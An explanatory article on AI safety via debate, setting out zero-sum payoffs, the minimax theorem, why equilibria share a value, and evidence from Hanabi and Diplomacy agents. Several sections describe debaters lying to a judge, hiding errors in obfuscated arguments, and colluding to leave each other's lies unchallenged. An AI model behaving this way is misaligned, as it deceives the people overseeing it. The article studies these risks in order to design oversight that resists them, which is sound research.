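# Zero-sum structure and the minimax theorem in two-player AI debate

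## What is a two-player debate, and what makes it zero-sum?

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model standing in for one, and the judge's decision sets each system's reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. It is now one of the main approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of getting accurate feedback to a strong system from a weaker supervisor.

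Training from human approval works when a person can recognise a good answer. On a hard question, the answer may contain a flaw that the person would never find. But another AI system, about as capable as the one that gave the answer, might find the flaw and show it to the person. If that objection is itself flawed, the first system can point that out.

Mathematically, debate is a game, and in its original form it is zero-sum, meaning that one debater gains whatever the other loses. Much of the theory of debate depends on this property.

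### The 2018 protocol

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training pushes each debater to maximise its own probability of winning.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose whichever debater said the most useful true thing. After training, the system doesn't need to run the debate, so when a user asks a question, it stops at step 2.

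Irving and colleagues illustrate the exchange with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would give Bob the win. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater resigns because it doesn't expect anything else it could say to change the judge's mind.

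Neither debater lists the merits of Alaska and Bali side by side. If Alice had dropped Alaska at its second turn and proposed Hawaii, Bob should have won immediately, since Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debate follows one path through the tree of everything the two sides could have said, so the judge can read it in a minute. But one path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters chose their moves well. The judge doesn't learn much from a debate between two weak debaters, so the theory focuses on debaters who play as well as they can.

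### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

The players in the debate game are the two debaters. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a formal model of debate that treats the judge as part of the rules instead of as a third player.

A *pure strategy* is a complete rule for what to say in every situation. For example, Alice's rule might be to open with Alaska, answer Bali with the passport, answer Hawaii with the price of flights, and so on for anything Bob might say. A *mixed strategy* chooses among pure strategies at random, so Alice might open with Alaska seven times in ten and with Bali the other three. The *expected payoff* is the average reward over the randomness in both strategies and in the judge. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, a debater that wins 70% of the time has an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

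A *best response* is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff against a given opponent. If Bob always says Bali and doesn't know that passports can be expedited, Alice's best response might be to say Alaska and bring up the passport. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each debater's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing only its own. If Bob learns about expedited passports and now does better by mentioning them, the old pair of strategies was not an equilibrium. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) introduced this definition and proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may use mixed strategies.

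A debate is zero-sum when the second debater's payoff is always −*u*, where *u* is the first debater's payoff. In a plain win-or-lose debate, *u* is +1 or −1. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could instead give the first debater any score between −1 and 1 and the second debater its negative, which is still zero-sum. They prefer this because a debater who is behind in a win-or-lose game has reason to gamble, possibly by saying something misleading, whereas graded scores discourage gambles that worsen the average result.

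Training code often uses a different scale. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, sampled an AI judge's vote eight times and paid Alice the fraction *r* of votes in its favour and Bob 1 − *r*. With six votes of eight, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob 0.25. These rewards add up to one, so the game is strictly constant-sum, but doubling each reward and subtracting one turns it into a zero-sum game:

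*u* = 2*r* − 1 for Alice, and 2(1 − *r*) − 1 = 1 − 2*r* = −*u* for Bob.

The 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.5 and −0.5. This doesn't affect the players' choices. *Game Theory Basics I* (Nachbar, 2023) explains that multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to them all, doesn't change that player's best responses, so the equilibria stay the same too.

### Fixed sides and free answers

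People use the word "debate" for two rather different games, and claims about honesty mean different things in each.

With *free answers*, each debater chooses what to defend, as in the 2018 protocol described above. Irving and colleagues stress that nobody in that protocol has to lie, because both debaters can give the same true answer and compete only over who supports it better. Kovařík and Carey's model also has free answers, which the debaters choose simultaneously before arguing in turn. If a coin flip decides who argues first and the rules otherwise treat the debaters alike, neither has a built-in advantage when choosing an answer.

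With *fixed sides*, one debater must defend a claim and the other must attack it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses this form: Alice defends a piece of work, such as a research paper, and Bob looks for flaws. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues in effect use it too. Their Alice may write any solution to a mathematics problem, but Bob earns reward only when the judge rejects it. In some runs they prompted Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, but Bob's reward was still 1 − *r*, so Bob lowered its own reward by persuading the judge to accept a correct solution.

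In some designs, only one debater chooses its answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debates in which the experimenters assigned both answers with "open" debates, in which one debater argued for the answer the same model would have given if asked directly. Its opponent had to argue for the other answer.

When both debaters can choose what to argue, an equilibrium in which both tell the truth is possible. If the sides are fixed and the claim is true, Bob must try to make it look false, so no equilibrium can have him arguing sincerely for the truth. The sensible test of a fixed-sides debate is therefore whether the debater on the correct side wins.

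### Why the rewards are opposed

Because the debaters' rewards are opposed, each has an incentive to find flaws in the other's argument, and nobody has to tell them in advance what a flaw looks like. Bob gains reward for any flaw he can demonstrate in Alice's argument, and he gains more for flaws the judge would care about more.

In a debate of two statements, Alice makes a statement *x*, Bob replies with *y*, and a judge *H* accepts or rejects Alice's claim. If both play as well as possible, Alice wins exactly when there is an *x* that *H* would accept whatever Bob replies. The judge could never go through every possible reply, but Bob gains by finding one that refutes *x*, so if a strong Bob fails, there probably isn't one. Irving and colleagues extend this to longer debates and show that, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any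 problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Without debate, the same judge could only check answers that come with a short proof.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest. They decided against it because the designers have no prior definition of honesty on which to base the reward, so the debaters could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false.

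### The central claim

Opposed rewards give Bob a reason to expose lies, but they don't guarantee that he can or that the judge will be convinced. For that, the 2018 proposal relies on a separate claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that in all Nash equilibria both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that ordinary training methods can find approximate equilibria, and that debaters at equilibrium are about as capable as AI systems trained without such a safety measure.

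"AI Safety via Debate" reports a test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit. When the pixels were picked at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the full image took turns revealing pixels, three each. At the start, one declared the true digit and the other a false one, and each had to argue for its choice. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time. That rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to declare its digit in advance, so the rules of the debate also affect who wins.

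The sides in this experiment were fixed, but the result bears on free answers. A win rate of 88.9% is an expected payoff of about 0.78 on the scale from −1 to 1. Suppose that each debater may choose only between always being honest and always lying, and that two debaters making the same choice win equally often. Alice's payoffs are then:

| | Bob honest | Bob lies |
|---|---|---|
| Alice honest | 0 | 0.78 |
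| Alice lies | −0.78 | 0 |

Alice earns more by being honest, whatever Bob does. The same is true of Bob, whose payoffs are these numbers with the sign reversed, so the only equilibrium is for both to be honest. If the judge were so easily misled that liars won 88.9% of the time, the game would still be zero-sum, but the two 0.78s would swap signs and the only equilibrium would be for both to lie.

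Real debaters have more than two strategies, so honesty can win on average without being the best strategy. The liar won about one in nine MNIST games. A debater that could recognise those images would do better by lying on them and telling the truth on the rest than by always being honest. The central claim therefore has to hold for every question, or nearly every one, before honesty is the best policy everywhere. The experiment also favoured the honest side in one respect, because debaters could not fake pixels, whereas a debater using language can make up facts. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement published with the paper, acknowledges that debate is not guaranteed to reach optimal play or correct statements.

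The most serious challenge to the central claim is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can sometimes produce, with little effort, a long argument that contains an error somewhere, while an equally able opponent has no practical way to find it, which makes lying easier than refuting the lie. The PSPACE result avoids this problem only because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

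In later work, Li and colleagues try to make the claim true by changing the rules. In their example, a statement is true if most of the published papers on a topic support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them do, when no majority does. Alice must then have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one paper at random from the two thirds, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four, chance of finding a misreported one, and repeating the check a few times makes detection very likely. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the statement, a single false report could create the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he is right. They prove that under these rules honesty is a *dominant* strategy, meaning a best response to anything the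 opponent does, and that this holds on each individual question. The proof covers problems that debaters can break into parts without such sensitivity. For other problems, it is still unsettled whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

### Which equilibrium?

The 2018 hope concerns *all* Nash equilibria, and so do later definitions. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting only if every equilibrium leads to a true answer. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), count a protocol as successful if, in every equilibrium, the answering debater is correct on almost all questions. Developers may one day have to rely on such statements about equilibria. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists the claims a developer would have to defend, and one is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of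 the game.

Nash's existence theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but a game can have several. Nachbar gives the standard example of how much their payoffs can differ. Two players each pick A or B and get nothing unless they match. If both pick A, they get 8 and 10 respectively, and if both pick B, they get 10 and 8. Both matches are equilibria, but the players disagree about which is better. In a third equilibrium, both players randomise, and each gets less on average than from either match. If one player follows the A equilibrium and the other follows the B equilibrium, both get nothing.

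A debate can easily have several equilibria too, for example when two true arguments persuade the judge equally well. Yet people who write about debate commonly speak of "the" equilibrium, and they usually justify this with the minimax theorem for zero-sum games. Does "the equilibrium" refer to one pair of strategies among many, or to something that all the equilibria share?

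## Why do all equilibria of a zero-sum debate have the same value?

A zero-sum debate can have one pair of equilibrium strategies or infinitely many, but Alice's expected payoff is the same in all of them. Her strategy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with Bob's strategy from any other. Both facts are closely tied to the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, and neither holds for games in general.

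### The minimax theorem

Suppose Alice is going to argue for Alaska as a vacation, either on cost or on scenery, and Bob only has time to research one of the two beforehand. Alice's expected payoffs, on the scale from −1 to 1, are:

| | Bob researches cost | Bob researches scenery |
|---|---|---|
| Alice argues cost | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Alice argues scenery | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The *floor* of one of Alice's strategies is the lowest expected payoff she could get with it, whatever Bob does. Always arguing cost has a floor of −0.2, and always arguing scenery has a floor of −0.4. The *ceiling* of one of Bob's strategies is the highest expected payoff Alice could get against it, which is 0.4 if he always researches cost and 0.6 if he always researches scenery. With pure strategies, then, Alice can guarantee herself at least −0.2 and Bob can hold her to at most 0.4, which leaves a gap of 0.6.

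Mixed strategies close the gap. If Alice tosses a fair coin to choose her argument, she gets 0.1 on average whichever topic Bob researches. If Bob researches costs with probability 5/8, she averages 0.1 whichever argument she makes. Neither player can guarantee a better result, because Alice can always secure an average of 0.1 and Bob can always prevent her from averaging more.

Von Neumann proved that the same thing happens in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for Alice's expected payoff when she plays the mixed strategy *x* and Bob plays *y*. Then

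max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = *v*.

The left side is the highest floor, or *maximin*, and the middle is the lowest ceiling, or *minimax*. The number *v* is the *value* of the game. A strategy of Alice's is *optimal* if its floor is *v*, and a strategy of Bob's is optimal if its ceiling is *v*. It wasn't obvious that every game would have a value. According to Raghavan's *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, the mathematician Émile Borel had suspected that some games would lack one even with mixed strategies.

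### Why the floor and the ceiling meet

Half of the theorem is easy. Take any strategy *x* for Alice and any strategy *y* for Bob. The floor of *x* is the least that *x* can earn, and the ceiling of *y* is the most that anything can earn against *y*, so

floor of *x* ≤ *u*(*x*, *y*) ≤ ceiling of *y*.

No floor is above any ceiling, so the maximin is at most the minimax. This holds even without mixed strategies, as it did for the pure strategies in the Alaska table.

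The hard half is showing that the two are equal. One way uses linear programming, the theory of maximising or minimising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) gives the argument, which is roughly as follows.

We first add a constant to all of Alice's payoffs to make them positive. This raises every floor and every ceiling by the same amount, so any gap between them stays the same.

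Alice wants a mixture with the highest possible floor *w*. She only needs to check it against Bob's pure strategies, because a mixed strategy of Bob's gives her an average of what his pure strategies give her, and an average is never below the lowest number in it. If she plays her pure strategy *i* with probability *x*ᵢ, the requirement is that Σᵢ *x*ᵢ *u*(*i*, *j*) ≥ *w* for each pure strategy *j* of Bob's. Now divide by *w* and write *p*ᵢ for *x*ᵢ/*w*. The probabilities add up to 1, so the *p*ᵢ add up to 1/*w*, and making *w* large means making that sum small. Alice's problem becomes:

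minimise Σᵢ *p*ᵢ, subject to Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *u*(*i*, *j*) ≥ 1 for every *j*.

Bob wants a mixture with the lowest possible ceiling *t*. The same steps, with *q*ⱼ for *y*ⱼ/*t*, turn his problem into:

maximise Σⱼ *q*ⱼ, subject to Σⱼ *u*(*i*, *j*) *q*ⱼ ≤ 1 for every *i*.

In both problems the unknowns can't be negative. The two problems use the same table of payoffs, one by columns and the other by rows, and each is the *dual* of the other. By the duality theorem of linear programming, two such problems have equal optimal totals whenever each has a solution that meets its constraints. Both do here, since Bob can set every *q*ⱼ to zero and Alice can make every *p*ᵢ very large. So 1/*w* = 1/*t*, and the highest floor equals the lowest ceiling.

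In the Alaska example, adding 1 to each payoff gives 0.8 and 1.6 in the first row and 1.4 and 0.6 in the second. The best *p* is 5/11 for each of Alice's arguments, and the best *q* is 25/44 for cost and 15/44 for scenery. Both pairs add up to 10/11, so the value of the shifted game is 11/10. Subtracting the 1 gives the original game's value, 0.1.

This outline assumes the duality theorem, which is the hard part of the proof. The theorem's standard proof uses Farkas's lemma, which shows that if one system of inequalities has no solution, a related system must have one. In the game, this means that for any number *c*, either Alice has a mixture that earns at least *c* against each of Bob's pure strategies, or Bob has a mixture that keeps her payoff below *c* for each of her pure strategies. The most Alice can guarantee herself therefore equals the least Bob can hold her to.

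The connection between linear programming duality and the minimax theorem came to light in October 1947, when George Dantzig described his new ideas on linear programming to von Neumann. Von Neumann replied with an impromptu lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to his theorem about games. Von Stengel points out that deriving the minimax theorem from duality is easy, but that Dantzig's 1951 derivation of duality from the minimax theorem has a gap, which later authors had to repair. The argument for debate uses the first derivation, which is sound.

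### Every equilibrium pays *v*

The rest of the proof is short and similar to the one in *Zero Sum Games* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001).

Suppose that (*x*, *y*) is an equilibrium.

1. Alice can't gain by changing *x*. So *u*(*x*, *y*) is the most she can get against *y*, which makes it the ceiling of *y*.
2. Bob can't gain by changing *y*. So −*u*(*x*, *y*) is the most he can get against *x*. Since Bob's payoff is always −*u*, he gets the most when Alice gets the least, and *u*(*x*, *y*) is therefore the floor of *x*.
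3. The floor of *x* and the ceiling of *y* are thus the same number. No floor is above any ceiling, so no strategy of Alice's has a higher floor than *x*, and no strategy of Bob's has a lower ceiling than *y*.

So *x* and *y* are both optimal, and *u*(*x*, *y*) = *v*. Since this equilibrium was arbitrary, every equilibrium gives *v* to Alice and −*v* to Bob.

Conversely, any two optimal strategies form an equilibrium. If *x* has floor *v* and *y* has ceiling *v*, then *u*(*x*, *y*) is at least *v* and at most *v*, so it equals *v*. Alice can't gain by changing her strategy, because no strategy earns more than *v* against *y*. Bob can't gain by changing his either, because Alice gets at least *v* with *x*, so he gets at most −*v* against it.

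It follows that equilibria are interchangeable. If (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′) are equilibria, all four strategies are optimal, so (*x*, *y*′) and (*x*′, *y*) are also pairs of optimal strategies and therefore equilibria with value *v*.

The proof uses the zero-sum condition only to convert Bob's payoff into Alice's, once in step 2 and once in the last sentence of the converse. The reasoning about Alice uses only *u* and would work in any game. If Bob's payoff were some other function, we could infer from his unwillingness to change that he was doing as well as he could for himself, but not that Alice was getting her floor. The proof would then fail at step 2.

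The three numbered steps show, without assuming it, that the highest floor equals the lowest ceiling in any zero-sum game that has an equilibrium. Combined with Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium, they give a second proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem. Nash's short note *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* remarks that in the two-player zero-sum case the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to the minimax theorem, and that any two equilibria give the players the same expectations.

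### Two honest arguments and a lie

Consider a debate with free answers in which each debater has three strategies. H1 and H2 are two different honest arguments for the true answer, and L is a lie. The rules treat the debaters alike. Alice's payoffs are:

| | Bob: H1 | Bob: H2 | Bob: L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: H1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Alice: H2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Alice: L | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

The value has to be 0. If Alice could guarantee herself more than 0, Bob could too by using the same strategy, and then their payoffs couldn't add up to 0. Raghavan proves this for all symmetric zero-sum games and adds that both players have the same set of optimal strategies.

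Alice's optimal strategies are the ones that never lie. Suppose she plays H1 with probability *p* and H2 otherwise. She gets 0 against either honest argument and 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p* against the lie. Her floor is 0 for every *p*, so every such mixture is optimal. If she lies with any probability ℓ above zero, she gets −0.6ℓ against H1, so her floor is below 0 and the strategy isn't optimal.

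Alice's and Bob's optimal strategies are therefore exactly the mixtures of H1 and H2. Any pair of these strategies is an equilibrium with value 0, so there are infinitely many equilibria. For example, Alice might always use H1 while Bob tosses a coin between H1 and H2, or Alice might use H2 nine times in ten while Bob always uses H1.

Equilibria with the same value can still perform differently against an opponent who lies. H1 scores 0.6 against a liar and H2 only 0.4, but nobody lies at equilibrium, so this difference doesn't affect the equilibrium payoffs. A developer who expects opponents to make mistakes therefore has a reason to prefer H1 that isn't reflected in the value. Symmetry alone makes the value 0, so it would still be 0 if lying beat both honest arguments.

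### Games whose equilibria cannot be recombined

In his 1951 paper, Nash called a game *solvable* if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that replacing one player's strategy in an equilibrium with that player's strategy from another equilibrium always gives an equilibrium. The solution of a solvable game is the set of all its equilibria. Two-player zero-sum games are always solvable in this sense.

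Many other games aren't, including the earlier one in which two players had to match on A or B. One of Nash's examples is a harsher matching game, in which both players get 1 if they choose the same option and −10 if they choose differently. Here too, players who follow different matching equilibria never match, so both get −10. In the remaining equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin and expects (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5.

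The two matching equilibria have equal payoffs but aren't interchangeable. In another of Nash's examples, the equilibria are interchangeable but can have different payoffs. Each player's choice decides only the other player's payoff, which is either 0 or 1. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and a player's expected payoff can be anything from 0 to 1. In a two-player zero-sum game, however, all equilibria have the same value and are interchangeable.

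### Debaters trained apart

If Alice plays an optimal strategy, she expects at least *v* against any opponent, including the Bob she trained with, a Bob from a different training run, and a Bob designed specifically to beat her. The textbook chapter *Strictly Competitive Games* concludes that each player can therefore pick an equilibrium strategy without knowing which equilibrium the other has in mind. In a symmetric win-or-lose debate the value is 0, so an optimal debater wins at least half its debates on average against any opponent.

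A developer could therefore train the two debaters in separate runs, or replace one with a newer model, without retraining the other to match. In Nash's matching game, any such replacement could lower the payoff from 1 to −10.

Real training only gets close to an equilibrium, but the property still holds approximately. Suppose that neither debater in the pair (*x*, *y*) could gain more than ε by changing strategy. Then *u*(*x*, *y*) is at most ε above the floor of *x* and at most ε below the ceiling of *y*. Since *v* lies between that floor and that ceiling, *x* guarantees Alice at least *v* − 2ε, and *y* holds her to at most *v* + 2ε. If we now pair Alice's strategy from this run with Bob's from another run that was equally close to equilibrium, neither debater can gain more than 4ε by changing strategy. For ε = 0.05, that limit is 0.2, which is looser than the 0.05 for each original pair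 but still small on a payoff scale from −1 to 1.

The guarantee covers only the payoff, and it requires that training found a strategy with a high worst-case payoff. A debater trained against only one opponent may do well against that opponent but have a very low worst-case payoff.

### Debaters whose choices are correlated

In an equilibrium, the two debaters randomise independently. But they are often copies of the same model, so they might be able to coordinate their random choices and reach outcomes that independent players can't.

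Game theorists describe such coordination with a *correlated equilibrium*. A shared random device draws a pair of strategies and privately tells each player its own. The device's distribution over pairs is a correlated equilibrium if no player, after hearing its strategy, would gain by playing a different one. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also uses a weaker notion, the *coarse* correlated equilibrium, which requires only that no player would gain by deciding to ignore the device before hearing its strategy. Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one.

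Correlation is valuable in many games. In Nash's matching game, two players who both see the same coin can agree to take the first option on heads and the second on tails. They then always match and get 1 each, whereas two players tossing separate coins expect −4.5 each.

A correlating device does not change Alice's equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum debate, which is still the value *v*. Alice can always ignore the device and play an optimal strategy, which earns her at least *v* whatever Bob's instructions are. If following the device gave her less than *v*, she would ignore it, so she gets at least *v* in any coarse correlated equilibrium. By the same reasoning, Bob can keep her payoff to at most *v*, so she gets exactly *v*. *Correlated optimin* (2026) includes a proof of this result for correlated equilibria.

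If the debaters randomise separately, each using its strategies as often as it does in a coarse correlated equilibrium, the result is a Nash equilibrium. If Alice could earn more than *v* against Bob's frequencies, she would already have gained by ignoring the device, so his frequencies hold her to *v* and are optimal. The same argument shows that hers are optimal. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (2023) also covers the approximate case, showing that if neither player could gain more than ε by ignoring the device, then neither can gain more than 2ε once they randomise separately.

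This property is useful when debaters are trained through repeated play. A player's *external regret* over a series of games is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single strategy throughout. When both players use learning methods that keep their average regret low, the distribution of their joint play over the series approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In a general-sum game, that may be far from any Nash equilibrium, but in a zero-sum debate, each player's average strategy approaches an optimal one. This result covers only the averages, so the strategies in use at the end of training may still be cycling.

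### A series of debates

A debater takes part in many debates during training, and one with a memory could let earlier debates affect later ones. Two debaters might tacitly agree not to challenge each other's lies, with each threatening to retaliate if the other breaks the agreement.

Such threats can sustain a wide range of behaviour in general-sum games. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) states the *folk theorem* for these games. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold that player. If a game repeats forever and the players care about their average payoffs, any achievable pair of averages that gives both players more than their minimax payoffs results from some equilibrium. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do better by cooperating but each gains by betraying the other.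 Both players betray each other if they play only once, but the endlessly repeated game has equilibria in which both cooperate because each would punish a betrayal later.

Such deals are impossible in a zero-sum debate. Alice's minimax payoff is *v* and Bob's is −*v*. Their payoffs always add up to zero, so if Alice averages more than *v*, Bob averages less than −*v*. No result is better for both of them than their minimax payoffs, so they have no deal to enforce with threats.

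In the example with H1, H2 and L, suppose that Alice and Bob both lie in every debate, for a payoff of 0 each. If Alice switches to H1 in one debate, she gets 0.6. Bob may want to punish her afterwards, but she can play H1 for the rest of the series and never expect less than 0. Her expected total is therefore higher than if she had kept lying, so mutual lying isn't an equilibrium of the series.

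If Alice plays an optimal strategy in each of *T* debates, ignoring the earlier ones, she expects at least *Tv* in total, and Bob can limit her to *Tv* in the same way. The series is therefore a zero-sum game with value *Tv*, and all its equilibria have that value. Irving and colleagues rely on this when they allow debaters to use information from past debates. They say that remembering the past doesn't change optimal play, because a strategy that treats each debate as separate weakly dominates any equilibrium of the series, so it never does worse.

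A debater can treat each debate separately without lowering its guaranteed score. A debater that remembers an opponent's bad habits can sometimes exploit them and score higher than one that starts afresh each time, but both score the same against an opponent that makes no mistakes.

### Cooperative play in Hanabi

Experiments with game-playing AI show how useful interchangeability is. The main ones, from 2020 and 2021, used systems that are now several generations old, but they directly measured what happens when researchers pair agents from separate training runs.

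Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to stack cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained agents by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with itself. For each training method, they produced 12 agents, using four network designs with three random seeds each. They then had every pair of agents trained by the same method play 10,000 games.

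Agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, a leading method of the time, scored 23.97 on average with their training partners but 2.52 with partners from other runs. The agents in each run had developed their own code. One agent gave a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

All the runs had found solutions of nearly the same quality, but strategies from different runs didn't work together, as in Nash's matching game on a larger scale. Hu and colleagues addressed the problem with a method called Other-Play, which randomly relabels the colours for each player during training so that a code based on particular colours stops working. Adding it to the basic method raised the average score with unfamiliar partners to 15.32. The best version, which also trained agents to predict which cards were playable,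 scored 24.06 with familiar partners and 22.07 with unfamiliar ones. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an ordinary self-play agent.

Later work has narrowed the gap further but has not removed the underlying problem. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found that Other-Play agents' scores still fell from 23.98 to 17.36 with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained by its own method, which in its simplest form uses no conventions, fell only from 20.52 to 20.41, so the method trades some skill for compatibility. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Other-Play agents also remain compatible when programmers implement the method differently. It trained 176 agents from 22 implementations for a newer cooperative game, Yokai, and kept the 11 implementations that played competently.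 Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one. The paper still describes standard training methods as prone to arbitrary conventions.

This may be less of a problem for language models. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Hanabi teams that combined one Grok 3 Mini with one or more copies of o4-mini scored between the 14.9 and 11.3 that the two models scored when each played only with copies of itself. The evidence is preliminary and covers a single pair of models. One plausible explanation is that both models learned their conventions from the same body of human writing and didn't have to invent a code.

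### Two and seven players in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, players compete to control a map of Europe, writing their moves in secret and revealing them at the same time. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, without human games. They did this for a two-player version, France against Austria, and for the standard seven-player version, both without negotiation. Both versions are zero-sum, so comparing them shows how much depends on having only two players.

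In the two-player version, DORA played 26 games against leading human players, half on each side. It averaged 78% of the points after a statistical correction for luck. It had never played against a human in training and didn't need to learn human conventions to beat these players.

That result doesn't mean DORA was close to optimal. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained opponents solely to beat it, and the best of these won 90.5% of their games. When DORA could also search for good moves during play, they still won 85.8%. An optimal player that took each side equally often would have scored at least 50% against anyone. DORA was far stronger than the best people but lost most of its games to these opponents, and the same could be true of a debater that wins against every opponent its developers try.

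In the seven-player game, equally good players would average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. One DORA agent scored 7.5% when it played among six copies of a DORA agent from a second training run. With the roles reversed, the agent from the second run scored 3.2%. The two runs differed only in their random seed. Players in this game have to support each other's attacks, and an order to support a move only works if it matches that move exactly, so each group of agents develops habits that an outsider doesn't share.

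DORA also had trouble with agents trained on human games. It scored 11.0% when playing alone against six copies of SearchBot, one of the strongest such agents, while SearchBot scored 1.1% when playing alone against six copies of DORA. Both agents were strong players of an equilibrium, or something near one, but the equilibria were different.

The evidence for the two-player side is less direct, since the study didn't pair DORA agents from different runs in the France and Austria game. The minimax theorem predicts that the agents' distance from optimal play would limit how badly they did in such pairs, but for DORA that distance was large. The theorem makes no such prediction for the seven-player game, even for perfect players. Researchers responded by building human play into training. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022)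 used much of DORA's method but kept the agent's strategy close to how people play, so that it would reach an equilibrium that its future opponents knew.

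## Does a unique value make the equilibrium honest?

A unique value does not make the equilibrium honest. The minimax theorem holds for any payoffs, including those set by a judge who prefers lies, so honesty requires a further assumption about how well true arguments persuade the judge.

### With fixed sides, the value can reveal the answer

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies yes-or-no questions on which Alice must argue for yes and Bob for no. The judge, called the verifier, is a short procedure that can put a few questions to human raters before it accepts or rejects Alice's claim. Alice's expected payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts, and Bob's is one minus that probability, so the game is constant-sum. Each yes-or-no question is a separate game with its own value.

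One of their examples asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice works through a written plan: find the studies, drop those with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. At each judgement call she states how likely a human rater is to agree with her. Suppose she drops a study and says a rater would see a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob stops the debate there, the verifier puts only that question to several raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. If Bob never stops her, her conclusion stands.

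The protocol has two guarantees. When the true answer is yes, Alice has an honest strategy that wins with probability at least *c* > 1/2, whatever Bob does. When the true answer is no, Bob has an honest strategy that limits Alice's probability of winning to at most *s* < 1/2, whatever she does. The value of the game is therefore at least *c* if the answer is yes and at most *s* if it is no, so anyone who knew the value would know the answer. For raters whose responses vary at random, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove both guarantees with *c* = 3/5 and *s* = 2/5.

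A single debate is weak evidence at those odds, because the debater on the wrong side may still win two times in five. If the judge instead holds 101 separate debates on the same question and goes with the majority, an honest debater on the correct side wins about 98% of the time.

The gap between 2/5 and 3/5 comes from the protocol and its assumptions, not from the minimax theorem. The proof assumes that the debaters can predict what raters would say, that the raters' judgements are the right standard, and that small prediction errors don't accumulate and change the conclusion. If most raters shared a misconception about what counts as a flaw, the game would still have a value, but that value would reflect the misconception.

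The online essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that if one side has to argue for a falsehood, developers with a tool that detected lying inside a model couldn't simply penalise every lie. The essay attributes this problem to zero-sum debate in general, but it arises only when the sides are fixed.

### With free answers, the value is always zero

When debaters choose their answers freely under symmetric rules, we can't infer anything about the answer or anyone's honesty from the value of 0. In the earlier example with two honest arguments, H1 and H2, and a lie, L, the game can change a lot while its value remains 0. In every version, honest arguments draw with each other, and so do two lies.

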